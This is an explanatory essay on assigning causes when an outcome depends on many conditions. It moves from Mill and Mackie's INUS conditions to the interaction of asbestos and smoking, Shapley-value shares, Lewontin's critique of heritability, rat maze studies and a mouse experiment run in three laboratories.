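# Assigning causes when an outcome depends on the whole context: cases from behavioural science and language models

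## What it means to call something a cause when many conditions are needed

A house fire needs something to ignite it, something to burn, a supply of oxygen and the absence of a sprinkler in the right place. If any one of these conditions were missing, the house would not burn, yet investigators usually name a single thing, such as a short circuit, as the cause. That answers what the owner and the insurer want to know, but it doesn't describe everything the fire depended on or show how to work out what percentage of the fire was due to the wiring.

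Causal attribution means tracing an outcome to what brought it about. Philosophers have argued about it for centuries because outcomes rarely depend on only one condition. A drug may calm one patient and agitate another, and a lesson may raise grades in one school but not in the next. Similarly, the effect of one training example on a language model (an AI system that learns to produce text from very large amounts of it) may depend on the other examples in the set. In such cases, a researcher can have excellent evidence that a change made a difference and still lack grounds for calling it "the" cause or assigning it a fixed share of the result.

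An *intervention* is a change someone makes to one factor from outside, so that any later difference in the outcome traces back to that change. *Background conditions* are all the other things in place at the time that the outcome may depend on. When someone flips a light switch, the flip is the intervention, and the bulb, the wiring and the power station are background conditions, which people rarely think about until one of them fails.

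### Mill's whole cause and Mackie's part of it

In *A System of Logic*, his nineteenth-century treatise on scientific reasoning, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill considered a man who dies after eating a particular dish and would not have died otherwise. Mill argued that although people will call eating the dish the cause of death, eating it need not always lead to death. Death invariably follows some combination of eating the dish, a particular bodily constitution, a particular state of health that day and perhaps even a certain state of the atmosphere. "The real Cause, is the whole of these antecedents", he concluded, and philosophically speaking, nobody has a right to call only one of them the cause.

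Mill also explained why the dish stands out. Eating it was an event, whereas the man's constitution and health were states that had already lasted for some time. The event completed the set of conditions and the effect began at once, so eating the dish seems more closely tied to the death than the states do, although all of them were equally necessary. Similarly, a man who takes mercury, goes outdoors and catches cold will blame the air, when the accurate statement is that he caught cold from exposure to the air while under the effect of mercury.

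People also name conditions other than the last one to occur as the cause. When a stone thrown into water sinks, one may say that it does so because the earth attracts it, because it is near enough to the earth for that attraction to outweigh the pull of other bodies, or because it is heavier than an equal volume of water. Any of these answers is acceptable in conversation, and Mill called the choice among them "capricious". People may even name an absence as the cause, as when they say that an army was surprised because the sentinel was off his post. Mill accepted this as ordinary speech, but he held that only positive conditions produce anything, and the sentinel's absence did not create the enemy or put the soldiers to sleep. He grouped all negative conditions under one heading, the absence of preventing causes.

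Defining a cause as the full set of necessary conditions is hard to fault logically but hard to use, because the list of conditions has no natural end. The house fire, for example, also required that no nuclear explosion destroy the earth just after the short circuit. If a cause must include the entire prior state of the world, no cause ever occurs twice, and no experiment could test a causal claim.

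In *Causes and Conditions*, the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) looked for something smaller than Mill's whole set of conditions that could still be called a cause. His example was a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The experts know that the short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. They also know that it was not sufficient, since the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with an efficient sprinkler in the right spot. According to Mackie, they mean that the short circuit belonged to a set of conditions that were together enough for the fire, and that the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. The set itself was not necessary, because fires can start in other ways.

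Mackie called such a factor an *INUS condition*: an **i**nsufficient but **n**ecessary part of a set of conditions that is itself **u**nnecessary but **s**ufficient for the outcome. Let A be the short circuit, let X be the rest of its set (the inflammable material, the missing sprinkler and so on), and let Y cover all the other complete sets that would start a fire, including the one with the oil stove. A is an INUS condition of the fire, P, when "AX or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P but neither A nor X is sufficient alone.

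In this definition, "necessary" means only that the other conditions in this particular set are not sufficient without A. Something else might have filled A's place. According to *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens, 2007), the definition in Mackie's later book of 1974 uses "non-redundant" instead, which is better because it is harder to misread. Some causes are necessary in the stricter sense that the outcome never occurs without them. The yellow fever virus, for example, belongs to every set of conditions sufficient for yellow fever, although an immune person can receive the virus and stay well.

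On this analysis, someone who says that A caused P usually implies that A is at least an INUS condition of P, that A was present on the occasion, that the other conditions in its sufficient set were also present, and that no other sufficient set was complete. Fire investigators work this way when they trace the course of a fire, find the short circuit and the flammable material, and rule out the stove. Anyone who disputes their finding has to challenge one of those steps.

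Mackie stressed that a person can know all this without being able to list what X and Y contain. Everyone knows that eating sweets causes tooth decay, even though nobody can list all the conditions that let some people eat sweets and keep their teeth. He called such knowledge "gappy". Most experimental knowledge has the same gaps. A scientist who intervenes on one factor and sees the outcome change has learned that the factor mattered under the conditions of that experiment, but may have only a rough idea of what those conditions were. Many of the problems arise when someone repeats the experiment where X is different.

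### Why the short circuit and not the oxygen

Under Mackie's definition, the inflammable material and the oxygen are INUS conditions of the fire in exactly the same way as the short circuit. The definition separates the factors that mattered from those that did not, but it gives no basis for choosing one relevant factor as the cause.

*Causal selection* means choosing one of several needed conditions and calling it "the cause". The Swedish philosopher Germund Hesslow distinguished this from the problem of causal connection, and did so admirably well, according to *A Disease by any other Name…*. Causal connection is the problem of finding out which of the many factors correlated with an outcome actually cause it. This takes up most of a scientist's time, and causal selection begins once it is done. Hesslow wrote a chapter on causal selection in Hilton's collection *Contemporary science and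 natural explanation* (1988). The choice has practical consequences in medicine. Epidemiologists tend to single out genetic factors when they explain a disease and treat other causally relevant factors as secondary, according to Research Portal's *Causation and Genetic Diseases*, a description of a philosophical research project.

Much of the puzzle goes away once the causal question is stated in full. Causal questions nearly always involve a *contrast*. They ask why one outcome occurred rather than another, given one factor rather than another. "Why did the house burn?" normally means "Why did it burn last night, after thirty years unharmed?" Oxygen was present for all thirty years, so it cannot explain why the house burned last night and not earlier, but the short circuit can. Now suppose that engineers keep a chamber free of oxygen so that sparks in it do no harm, and that one day air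 leaks in and the chamber burns. The engineers will correctly name the oxygen as the cause, because the sparks were there every day, although the chemistry of the fire is the same as in the house.

Mackie made the same point with what he called the causal field, the range of cases within which a cause must distinguish those where the effect occurs from those where it does not. For example, what caused a man's skin cancer depends on which cases we compare, even though the facts about him and his cancer stay the same. If the question is why he developed cancer now and not earlier in his life, the answer may be a dose of radiation. If the question is why he developed cancer when other men exposed to the same radiation did not, the answer cannot be radiation, because all of them had it, but it might be something in his constitution.

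Mill had seen this too, in a footnote replying to a critic who objected that when a person dies of poison, nobody would call his possession of bodily organs the cause. Mill agreed, and explained that nobody needs to be told that a man has organs. But if Faust and the devil Mephistopheles drank poison together, it would make sense to say that Faust died because he had a body, while Mephistopheles survived because he was a spirit.

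Hesslow applied the idea to disease. The main conclusion in Wulff's *Comments on Hesslow's 'What is a Genetic Disease?'* is that genes and environment both determine disease, and that the importance people attach to either depends on the causal field they have chosen. A clinician who looks only at the gene may miss that removing a necessary environmental factor would prevent or cure the disease. Wulff accepted this but suspected that Hesslow went a little too far.

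Comparing an outcome with a case where it did not occur can rule out many candidate causes, but it may leave more than one. Suppose a forest burns after lightning strikes dry leaves, and last month there was neither lightning nor a dry leaf. The comparison with last month leaves both as candidates, but most people will still name the lightning. *What Explains Causal Selection?* (Woodward, 2026) reviews psychological experiments on such choices, many of them by Thomas Icard and colleagues. When an outcome needs two factors together, people favour the abnormal one, meaning the one that is rare or breaks a norm. In one story, staff may take pens from a secretary's desk but faculty members may not. A staff member and a faculty member each take a pen, none is left, and the secretary cannot write down an important message. People rate the faculty member's action higher as a cause. When either factor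 alone would have been enough, people instead favour the more normal one.

Icard and colleagues proposed a formula that fits both patterns. For a candidate factor C they add two products: the probability that C is absent times how necessary C is for the outcome, and the probability that C is present times how sufficient it is. When the outcome needs both C and a second factor A, C's necessity is 1, and its sufficiency equals the probability that A is present. So:

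strength of C = (1 − P(C)) × 1 + P(C) × P(A)

In the house fire example, oxygen is always present, and we can assume that a short circuit happens on one day in a thousand. The short circuit then scores 0.999 + 0.001 × 1 = 1, the maximum, while oxygen scores 0 + 1 × 0.001 = 0.001. People appear to discount constant factors even more than the formula does. Woodward cites 1991 experiments by Cheng and Novick in which subjects did not judge a factor that is always present to be a cause at all. He thinks the formula fits much of the data, but not all of it.

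Mill thought the choice was capricious. David Lewis, whose 1973 theory of causation dominated the field for decades, declined to discuss the matter and referred to principles of "invidious discrimination". Philosophers now mostly accept that the choice reflects the interests of whoever is explaining, but *Causal selection in context* (2025) reports that they still disagree about whether this makes it capricious. Woodward argues that it doesn't, because the choices are regular and often serve a purpose. For example, citing the wiring rather than the atmosphere points a landlord to the factor that would be best to intervene on, since the landlord can have only the wiring replaced.

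Woodward seems right about the regularity, but it doesn't mean that the selected factor contributed more to the outcome. In Mill's example, when the chairman of an assembly breaks a tied vote, people may hold him responsible for the resulting law, even though his vote counted no more than any other on the winning side. The score of one thousandth for oxygen is a prediction of what people will say about the fire, which needed the oxygen as much as it needed the short circuit.

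### Four accounts of a causal claim

Philosophers also disagree about what a causal claim asserts. On the *regularity* view, "short circuits cause fires" means that fires follow short circuits whenever certain other conditions hold. Mill's invariable sequence is one version, and Mackie's INUS condition is a more careful one. The view requires a pattern across cases but no hidden tie between cause and effect.

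The *counterfactual* view compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. On this view, the short circuit caused the fire because there would have been no fire without it. David Hume stated this idea in the eighteenth century: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". He presented it as a restatement of the regularity view, but *Causation* points out that it is a different idea, and Lewis built his theory on it.

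On the *interventionist* view, which Woodward defends, a factor is a cause of an outcome if intervening on the factor would change the outcome under at least some background conditions. This view is close to experimental practice. It also allows different causal questions about the same system, such as what total effect a change has or how much of that effect occurs through a particular path.

On the *mechanistic* view, a cause must lead to its effect through a connected process or an arrangement of working parts. An investigator gives a mechanism by showing, for example, that current overheated a wire, the wire set fire to its insulation, and the insulation lit the curtains. Strevens offers a reading of Mackie that leans towards this view, in which causal claims in terms of INUS conditions describe a world that already contains physical causal connections but do not explain what those connections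 are.

All four accounts agree about the short circuit but differ over the missing sprinkler. On the counterfactual view, its absence is a cause because there would have been no fire with a sprinkler. The interventionist view also counts it as a cause, since installing a sprinkler would have changed the outcome. But no process connects the missing sprinkler to the burning curtain, so a mechanist has to say, much as Mill did about the sentinel, that absences matter in some other way. Woodward takes all causal claims to be about what happens under interventions, and he attributes their variety to the different questions people ask about interventions. He prefers this to dividing causation into difference-making in some cases and processes in others.

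Experimenters and courts both use the *but-for test*, which comes from the counterfactual view. A factor passes if the outcome would not have occurred had the factor been absent and all else started the same. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, a set of lecture notes on Mackie's later book, gives his phrase for such a factor, "necessary in the circumstances", and lists cases that trouble the test. One is overdetermination, where two causes are each enough. Lightning strikes a barn full of straw just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette end into the same spot. The barn would have burned without the lightning, and it would have burned without the cigarette, so neither passes, yet something caused the fire. Mackie responded that the ordinary concept of a cause gives no clear answer here, and that people are free to add a rule. Similar trouble arises when a backup would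 take over from a missing part, as some components of language models do.

### Asbestos, smoking and the arithmetic of shares

The but-for test finds too little in the barn case, but it can also seem to find too much, which real numbers help to show. *Asbestos Exposure, Cigarette Smoking and Death Rates* (Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman, 1979) compared asbestos workers with men who had not worked with asbestos, and divided both groups by whether they had a history of smoking. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* reprinted the lung-cancer death rates in 1984, and a Virginia Commonwealth University page for students, *Age Standardized Lung Cancer Death Rates for Cigarette Smoking and/or Occupational Exposure*, reproduces them. The rates are in deaths per 100,000 man-years, meaning the deaths to expect among 100,000 men in one year, adjusted to give every group the same mix of ages.

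| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| No smoking | 11 | 58 |
| Smoking | 123 | 602 |

No one assigned these men to smoke or to work with asbestos. Reading the differences between the cells as effects therefore assumes that the four groups were alike in everything else that affects lung cancer, and the adjustment accounts only for age. The assumption is acceptable here because the example is meant to show the arithmetic.

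Two factors are *additive* when their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects. Mill gave the standard example in the chapter *Of the Composition of Causes*, where one force pushes a body north, another pushes it east, and both have their full effect. If asbestos and smoking were additive, the rate for men with both would have been roughly 170 (the baseline of 11, plus 47 from asbestos alone and about 111 from smoking alone), but it was 602.

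The two factors therefore *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of the other, and their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects. Asbestos was associated with 47 extra deaths among men who did not smoke and 479 among smokers, so the table gives no single effect of asbestos.

The teacher who put the table online asked students whether tobacco or asbestos is associated with more lung cancer, which sounds like a question with a simple answer.

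We can apply the but-for test to the men with both exposures. If they had smoked but never worked with asbestos, we would expect 123 deaths instead of 602, so 479 of the deaths, or about 80%, would not have occurred without the asbestos. If they had worked with asbestos but never smoked, we would expect 58 deaths, so 544 of the 602, or about 90%, would not have occurred without smoking. Both calculations are correct, and the two shares add up to 170%.

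The two percentages can add up to more than 100% because many of the same deaths would be prevented by removing either exposure. Without asbestos, the rate would fall by 80%, which is the figure a factory inspector needs. Without smoking, it would fall by 90%, which is the figure an anti-smoking campaign needs. We can't tell from these figures which individual men would have lived.

Suppose someone insists on a pie all the same. Dividing an outcome into shares, one for each factor, is *apportioning*, and the amount to apportion here is the excess over the baseline. The published table gives that excess as 590. (Subtracting 11 from 602 gives 591, and subtracting 11 from 123 gives 112 where the table has 111. Presumably the printed differences come from rates before rounding, and the sums that follow use them.) Of the 590, asbestos alone accounts for 47 and smoking alone for 111. That leaves

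590 − 47 − 111 = 432

which is the interaction term. It amounts to 73% of the excess and belongs to the pair. It is also the overlap that pushed the percentages past 100, since the but-for test adds all 432 to the count for asbestos and then adds all 432 again to the count for smoking.

Dividing the total between asbestos and smoking therefore requires a decision about how to allocate the 432. One method is to add the factors one at a time and credit each with the increase it produces. If asbestos is added first, it is credited with 47 and smoking with the remaining 543. If smoking is added first, it is credited with 111 and asbestos with 479. The share credited to asbestos is about ten times as large when it is added second.

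The *Shapley value* removes the dependence on order by averaging. It is a rule for shares that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the winnings of a group of players, and it gives each factor its average added effect over all orders in which the factors could be introduced. Here there are two orders:

asbestos: (47 + 479) / 2 = 263

smoking: (111 + 543) / 2 = 327

The shares add up to 590, as they should. With two factors, each factor's share is its separate effect plus half of the interaction term, so asbestos gets 47 + 216 and smoking gets 111 + 216. The work grows quickly with more factors, since three factors have six possible orders and ten have more than three million.

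The Shapley value divides the whole effect with nothing left over, and it gives equal shares to factors that contribute equally. These are good reasons to choose it as a rule for dividing effects, but it is still a choice. The men in the study were not exposed in two orders at once, and nothing in the table or in a lung corresponds to splitting the interaction equally. It would be as reasonable to split it in proportion to the separate effects, on the ground that the stronger factor should get more of the joint effect.

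| Rule | Asbestos | Smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos introduced first | 47 | 543 |
| Smoking introduced first | 479 | 111 |
| Shapley value | 263 | 327 |
| In proportion to separate effects | 176 | 414 |

Each of the four rows uses the same death rates and adds up to 590. Someone who knew every biological detail of how asbestos and smoke damage a lung would still have to choose which row to use.

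The scale is also a choice. The published table gives each rate as a multiple of the baseline: 5.2 for asbestos alone, 10.9 for smoking alone and 53.2 for both. The product of the two separate figures is about 57, close to 53.2, so someone who thinks in multiples could say that asbestos raises the risk about fivefold whether or not a man smokes, and that the two factors hardly interact. Someone who counts deaths would find, from the same four rates, 432 more than the two separate effects add up to. The Shapley shares also shift a little with the scale. Asbestos gets 45% of the 590 deaths above the baseline, but 41% when the rule is applied to the logarithms of the multiples.

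### Three questions in one word

Someone who asks whether asbestos was the cause of these cancers may be asking whether it made a difference here, how large its share is, or whether it would make the same difference elsewhere. People regularly mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Among the smokers in this study, the rate with asbestos was nearly five times the rate without it. If the groups were otherwise comparable, this is strong evidence that asbestos made a difference, even if we don't know the remaining conditions that turn exposure into a tumour. This incomplete knowledge, which Mackie calls gappy, is enough to justify cleaning up a factory.

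When factors are additive, the order in which they are introduced doesn't matter, and all the rules in the table agree on each factor's share. When factors interact, the�share depends on the rule, so a share reported without its rule means very little. The biologist Richard Lewontin made a version of this argument against attempts to divide a trait between genes and environment.

Whether the difference would be the same elsewhere depends on *stability*, the degree to which a cause-effect relation continues to hold when background conditions change. In Woodward's example, the probability that a poison kills a person who swallows it does not depend on how many other people swallow it, so the relation holds both in a town where poisoning is rare and in one where it is common. Even with this stable effect, the poison will account for quite different shares of the deaths in the two towns.

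A later study matched the 1979 asbestos figures only in part. Safety+Health's *Smoking, asbestos exposure ups workers' lung cancer death risk* describes this study, which used death records going back to the early 1980s and covered more than 2,000 workers exposed to asbestos and 50,000 who were not. Among non-smokers, asbestos exposure was associated with a 5.2-fold risk of dying from lung cancer, the same multiple as in 1979. For smokers exposed to asbestos, the multiple was a little over 28, whereas Hammond and colleagues had found 53. It reached 37 in those smokers who also had asbestosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling the fibres. The two studies may have differed in how heavily the men were exposed, how much they smoked or what else they breathed, and we cannot tell from the multiples alone which of these mattered.

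## Maze-running rats and mice: strain, environment and laboratory

Experimenters can choose both the genes and the surroundings of laboratory animals, whereas nobody assigned the men in the asbestos study to their jobs or decided whether they smoked. Rats and mice therefore offer a cleaner test of whether an outcome can be divided into shares, one for each cause.

Psychologists began breeding rats for skill in mazes in the 1920s. As Wahlsten (1972) recounts, Edward Tolman tried it for two generations and gave up, because the same rat's scores in his maze were hardly consistent. Robert Tryon then used a more reliable maze, and by the 22nd generation the error scores of his two lines barely overlapped. Psychologists call such lines "maze-bright" and "maze-dull".

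Cooper and Zubek (1958), in *Effects of enriched and restricted early environments on the learning ability*, raised bright and dull rats in different cages and then counted their errors in mazes. Rats in enriched cages lived in groups with many objects to explore. Normal cages also held groups but were barren, and restricted cages offered less still. The mean errors were:

| Cage | Bright rats | Dull rats | Gap |
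|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 169.7 | 169.5 | −0.2 |
| Normal | 117.0 | 164.0 | 47.0 |
| Enriched | 111.2 | 119.7 | 8.5 |

The difference between the strains is close to zero in restricted cages, large in normal ones and small in enriched ones. The effect of the cage depends just as much on the strain. With a normal cage instead of a restricted one, a bright rat makes about 53 fewer errors and a dull rat about 6 fewer. With an enriched cage instead of a normal one, the bright rat makes about 6 fewer and the dull rat about 44 fewer.

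The samples are small. The restricted and enriched groups together had 43 rats, and the normal figures come from 22 control rats, 11 of each strain, in a separate experiment by Hughes and Zubek. Comparing the rows therefore assumes that the two experiments were otherwise alike. Cooper and Zubek concluded that enrichment had made the dull rats equal to the bright ones, because the remaining gap of 8.5 errors was not statistically significant. But their test statistic implies a standard error of about 10, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from 12 errors in the dull rats' favour to 29 in the bright rats' favour. The maze problems may also have been too hard for the restricted rats and too easy for the enriched ones, which would hide differences in ability in both groups.

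The broad pattern is still clear. How much of the difference in maze errors is due to genes depends on where the rats grew up. Strain makes a difference of 47 errors among rats raised in normal cages and practically none among those raised in restricted cages.

### Dividing the variation

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) used the example of building a wall to explain why the question is mistaken. If two men lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by the volumes of mortar and brick. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to say that genes supplied a certain number of inches of someone's height and the environment supplied the rest.

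Scientists usually get round this by dividing something else. They ask how much of the *variation* in height within a population goes with variation in genes, and how much with variation in environment. The *analysis of variance* is the standard statistical method for this. It compares each individual with the population average and splits the difference into parts:

Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e

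Y is the individual's score and m is the population average. G is the average score of everyone with the same genes, and E is the average score of everyone in the same environment. GE is the interaction, the part of the group's score beyond the sum of the genetic and environmental parts. The last term, e, is individual variation that the other terms don't cover.

Suppose a colony has equal numbers of bright and dull rats, with half of each strain in normal cages and half in enriched ones. The average rat makes 128.0 errors. Dull rats in normal cages average 164.0, which is 36.0 above the colony average. Dull rats average 13.9 above it across both environments, and rats in normal cages average 12.5 above it across both strains. The remaining 9.6 is the interaction between strain and environment.

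Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so we square these parts. This gives 193 for strain, 157 for cage and 93 for the interaction, for a total of 442 (the rounded figures add up to 443). Strain then accounts for 44% of the variance. *Heritability* is this kind of figure, the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that goes with genetic differences between its members.

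Now suppose that the other half of the colony lives in restricted cages instead of normal ones. The same calculation gives a very different result:

| Share of variance | Half normal, half enriched | Half restricted, half enriched |
|---|---|---|
| Strain | 44% | 0.6% |
| Cage | 35% | 98.8% |
| Interaction | 21% | 0.6% |

(These sums use only the group averages. Rats of the same strain in the same kind of cage also differ from each other, and including those differences would lower every percentage.)

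The strains are the same in both columns, and so is each strain's response to each cage. Changing only the mix of cages reduces the share of variation associated with strain from nearly half to almost nothing.

### Lewontin's argument

Lewontin concluded that the analysis of variance is local, meaning its result depends on which genotypes and environments the population contains and how common each is. A small environmental share can mean that the trait hardly responds to the environment, or that everyone in the population lives in much the same environment. The analysis can't distinguish these cases because it measures both genes and environments by their effects on the trait. Anyone who wants to change the environment needs to know which case it is.

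He argued that researchers should study the *norm of reaction*, the curve showing what one genotype produces in each of a range of environments. The bright rats' errors fall steeply from restricted to normal cages and then level off. The dull rats' errors barely change at first and then fall steeply. The two curves contain everything in the first table, and they stay the same however many rats live in each kind of cage. The percentages from an analysis of variance depend on both the curves and the numbers of rats, so nobody can recover the curves from the percentages alone.

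Genetic variance is therefore not the variation that would remain if everyone had the same environment, although people often describe it that way. The educational psychologist Arthur Jensen did so in 1969, and Lewontin showed that this was wrong. In the colony with half its rats in normal cages and half in enriched ones, the variance is 442. Moving every rat to a normal cage removes all the environmental variation but raises the variance to 552, because the strains differ most in normal cages. Moving every rat to an enriched cage lowers it to 18. Making the rats genetically uniform can also raise the variance. A colony of only dull rats, spread over the same cages, has a variance of 491, because dull rats respond more to the difference between those cages.

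Heritability is therefore a poor guide to what an intervention would achieve. A trait can have a heritability of 100% in today's population and still change completely when the environment changes. Lewontin pointed out that otherwise nobody could treat inborn errors of metabolism, disorders in which a faulty gene disrupts the body's chemistry.

Lewontin wrote the paper in response to two articles by the geneticist Newton Morton and his colleagues, but it appeared during a wider dispute over Jensen's claims. As Steven Rose describes in a commentary printed with Lewontin's article in 2006, Jensen had put the heritability of IQ at about 80% and inferred that the average difference in scores between Black and white Americans must reflect genetic differences. An example with two colonies of rats shows why this inference fails. Suppose each colony has equal numbers of bright and dull rats, but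 one lives in normal cages and the other in enriched ones. Within each colony, strain accounts for all of the difference between the bright and dull averages. The averages of the two colonies differ by 25 errors, entirely because of the cages, since both colonies have the same mix of strains.

Heritability can also include causes that few people would think of as genetic. Lewontin described a case in which a person's biochemistry affects the pigment in their skin, employers discriminate against them because of it, and they earn less as a result. The analysis of variance would count this as heritability of economic success. In one sense that would be correct, since a different gene would have led to a different income, but the link would disappear if employers stopped discriminating, even though nobody's genes had changed.

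### When the shares do mean something

Lewontin allowed one exception, for cases where genes and environment are additive. The norms of reaction are then parallel, so the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment, and the mix of environments does not affect the size of the genetic effect. The mix can still change the percentage of variance attributed to genes, because a wider range of environments adds to the total variance. The exception is useful only where additivity is a reasonable assumption.

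Researchers had given several reasons for assuming additivity, and Lewontin rejected them all. Some said that it was the simplest hypothesis, which he called a prejudice about how the world is built. Others treated it as a first approximation, just as a straight line approximates a short stretch of a curve. But such an approximation holds only near the point where it is made, and the dispute was about what happens further away. Researchers also pointed to analyses that had found only a small interaction. Yet in the colony with restricted and enriched cages, the interaction is 0.6% of the variance, and a researcher who studied only that colony would conclude that strain and cage are additive and be badly wrong about normal cages.

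Lewontin had little direct evidence, but it also went against additivity. He plotted Dobzhansky and Spassky's 1944 data on how well fruit fly larvae with different versions of one chromosome survived at three temperatures. A few versions did badly at every temperature, but most of the curves crossed, so the best version at one temperature was often not the best at another. Nobody can draw such curves for complex human traits, because experimenters can't raise people with the same genotype in a range of environments.

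Defenders of heritability can accept nearly all of this. A heritability estimate describes a population, as a literacy rate does, and either can be useful even though it differs between populations and changes over time. Animal breeders predict the results of selection using a narrower version of heritability, which counts only the genetic effects that add up. If this is 0.4 for a trait and the chosen parents are 10 units above the herd average, their offspring should be about 4 units above it, provided that conditions stay the same. Tryon's lines could not have separated if the rats' scores in his maze had not been heritable. Lewontin agreed that predicting selection was a legitimate use, but thought it had little importance for human welfare, since human genes change much more slowly than human societies.

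The philosopher C. Kenneth Waters calls a cause an *actual difference maker* if it varies within a population and its variation accounts for variation in the outcome. A factor is only a *potential* difference maker if changing it would change the outcome but it is the same for every member of the population. Among the rats in normal cages, strain is an actual difference maker and cage type is only a potential one. This is a fact about those rats, so it isn't arbitrary to single out strain as the cause of their differences. That would change if someone moved half the rats to a different type of cage, because strain and cage type would then both be actual difference makers. Waters's distinction doesn't divide the outcome between two such causes.

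I think the defence succeeds for heritability as a description. It does not support using the figure to predict what better schools or different cages would do.

### Forces on a particle, genes in a plant

If gravity and an electrical force both act on a particle, we can say how much of its acceleration comes from each. The philosopher Elliott Sober asked in 1988 why we can't do this for a person's height, and Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, takes up his examples. Each force acting alone would accelerate the particle by a definite amount, and the two amounts combine to give the actual acceleration. But neither genes nor environment alone would produce any height, so there are no separate amounts to combine.

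This difficulty remains even when there is no interaction in the data. Northcott imagines a farmer who grows three strains of corn with three fertilisers:

| Height in cm | SuperGro | FastGro | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive strain | 145 | 115 | 85 |
| Normal strain | 140 | 110 | 80 |
| Cheap strain | 135 | 105 | 75 |

The effects in the table are additive, since a better strain adds 5 cm whatever the fertiliser. We can therefore divide the *difference* between two plants into a part for strain and a part for fertiliser, as we could have done with the asbestos figures if the effects of the two exposures had been additive. But we can't divide the whole 145 cm of the tallest plant between genes and environment, because the table has no plant without genes to compare it with.

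Sober concluded that "there is no such thing as the way science apportions causal responsibility", and that different sciences handle the problem differently. Northcott disagrees. He proposes one measure for physics and biology alike, which is the outcome with the cause minus the outcome with some stated alternative, under the same background conditions:

strength of C = E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

Here E is the size of the effect, C₁ the actual level of the cause, C₀ the alternative and W the background conditions. If the alternative is no genes at all, the genes of the tallest plant have a strength of 145 cm. If it is no environment at all, the environment also has a strength of 145 cm. Compared with the average of the other options in the table, the plant's fertiliser has a strength of 45 cm and its strain 7.5 cm.

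Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, shows why the alternative matters to a farmer with a fixed budget. In a similar table, analysis of variance (ANOVA) attributes 36 times as much of the variation to fertiliser as to breed. If the budget would buy either a slightly better mix of fertilisers, which adds 3 units to average height, or a complete switch to the best breed, which adds 5, the farmer should still buy the seed. If it would buy either a larger improvement in fertiliser, which adds 7.5 units, or only a partial switch of breed, which adds 2.5, the farmer should buy the fertiliser. The analysis of variance gives the same result in both cases because it does not depend on which changes the farmer could make.

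Northcott is right that this is the better guide to action. For the rats, his formula reproduces the gaps in the first table, such as 44 errors for giving a dull rat an enriched cage instead of a normal one. But his measure does not divide an outcome into shares. It attributes all 145 cm of the same plant to genes and all 145 cm to environment, just as the but-for percentages for asbestos and smoking added up to more than 100. He asks instead how much the outcome differs between a cause and an alternative to it, which has an answer once someone has stated the alternative and the background conditions.

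### Why a missing interaction is weak evidence

Researchers often test for an interaction, find nothing significant and treat the factors as additive. The psychologist Douglas Wahlsten argued in 1990 that this is a mistake because such tests have low statistical *power*, meaning they are unlikely to detect a real effect.

An interaction is a difference between two differences, so it includes the random error of both. In an experiment with two strains, two environments and equal groups, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average strain difference. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average strain difference would therefore take four times as many animals. If the interaction is only half as large as the strain difference, an experimenter needs sixteen times as many animals to have the same chance of detecting it.

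A small study like Cooper and Zubek's can reliably detect an interaction between strain and cage only if it is very large. In their experiment, the gap between the strains was 38.5 errors smaller in enriched cages than in normal ones. If the gap in each type of cage had a standard error of about 10, the difference between the gaps would have a standard error of about 15, so a difference of 38.5 would be statistically significant. An interaction of 15 errors would still matter to anyone choosing cages, but the same experiment would reach significance only about one time in six. The other five times, a researcher might report that the effects of strain and cage were additive.

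### The same mice in three laboratories

Cooper and Zubek made their cages as different as they could, whereas Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek, in *Genetics of Mouse Behavior* (1999), tried to remove every difference between environments. They tested the same eight kinds of mice at the same time in Albany, Edmonton and Portland. Six were inbred strains, one was a cross between two of these, and one was a *knockout*, a strain in which geneticists had disabled a single gene, in this case the gene for one of the brain's serotonin receptors. Each laboratory tested 128 mice, 16 of each kind, which gave the study a 90% chance of detecting even modest interactions between strain and laboratory.

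The laboratories matched their conditions very closely. They used the same apparatus, food, bedding and light cycle, changed the cages on the same days, and began testing between 8.30 and 9.00 local time on 20 April 1998, when the mice were 77 days old. Some things still differed, including the tap water, the humidity and the people. The experimenter in Edmonton was highly allergic to mice and wore a respirator throughout.

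On several tests, the pattern of strain differences changed from one laboratory to another, so the effects of strain and laboratory were not additive. University of Alberta's *Mouse Behaviour*, a web page about Wahlsten's research, says people often assume that a laboratory may raise or lower all the scores without changing this pattern. The figures below are the share of variance that each factor would account for if it were the only one in the design. A dash means the effect was not significant at the 1% level.

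| Measure | Strain | Laboratory | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled in an open box | 0.600 | 0.157 | 0.059 |
| Extra movement after cocaine | 0.338 | 0.053 | 0.086 |
| Arms entered in a raised maze | 0.385 | 0.327 | 0.210 |
| Time in the maze's open arms | 0.082 | 0.212 | 0.066 |
| Time to reach a platform in water | 0.221 | – | – |
| Alcohol drunk | 0.483 | – | – |

The large strain differences were mostly consistent across the three laboratories. In all three, A/J mice were relatively inactive and C57BL/6J mice were very active. C57BL/6J mice also strongly preferred alcohol in every laboratory, while DBA/2J mice avoided it. Crabbe and colleagues note that the alcohol test ran for days in the home cage and involved very little handling, which may be why the laboratory made so little difference.

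The effect of the disabled gene was much less stable. In the raised maze, knockout mice were more active than ordinary mice of the same background strain in Portland, tended to be less active in Albany, and did not differ from them in Edmonton. A researcher working only in Portland could have reported that removing the receptor makes mice more active, with good statistical support for mice in that laboratory. Crabbe's group had earlier reported that these knockouts drank much more alcohol than ordinary mice, but none of the three laboratories found this in the new study.

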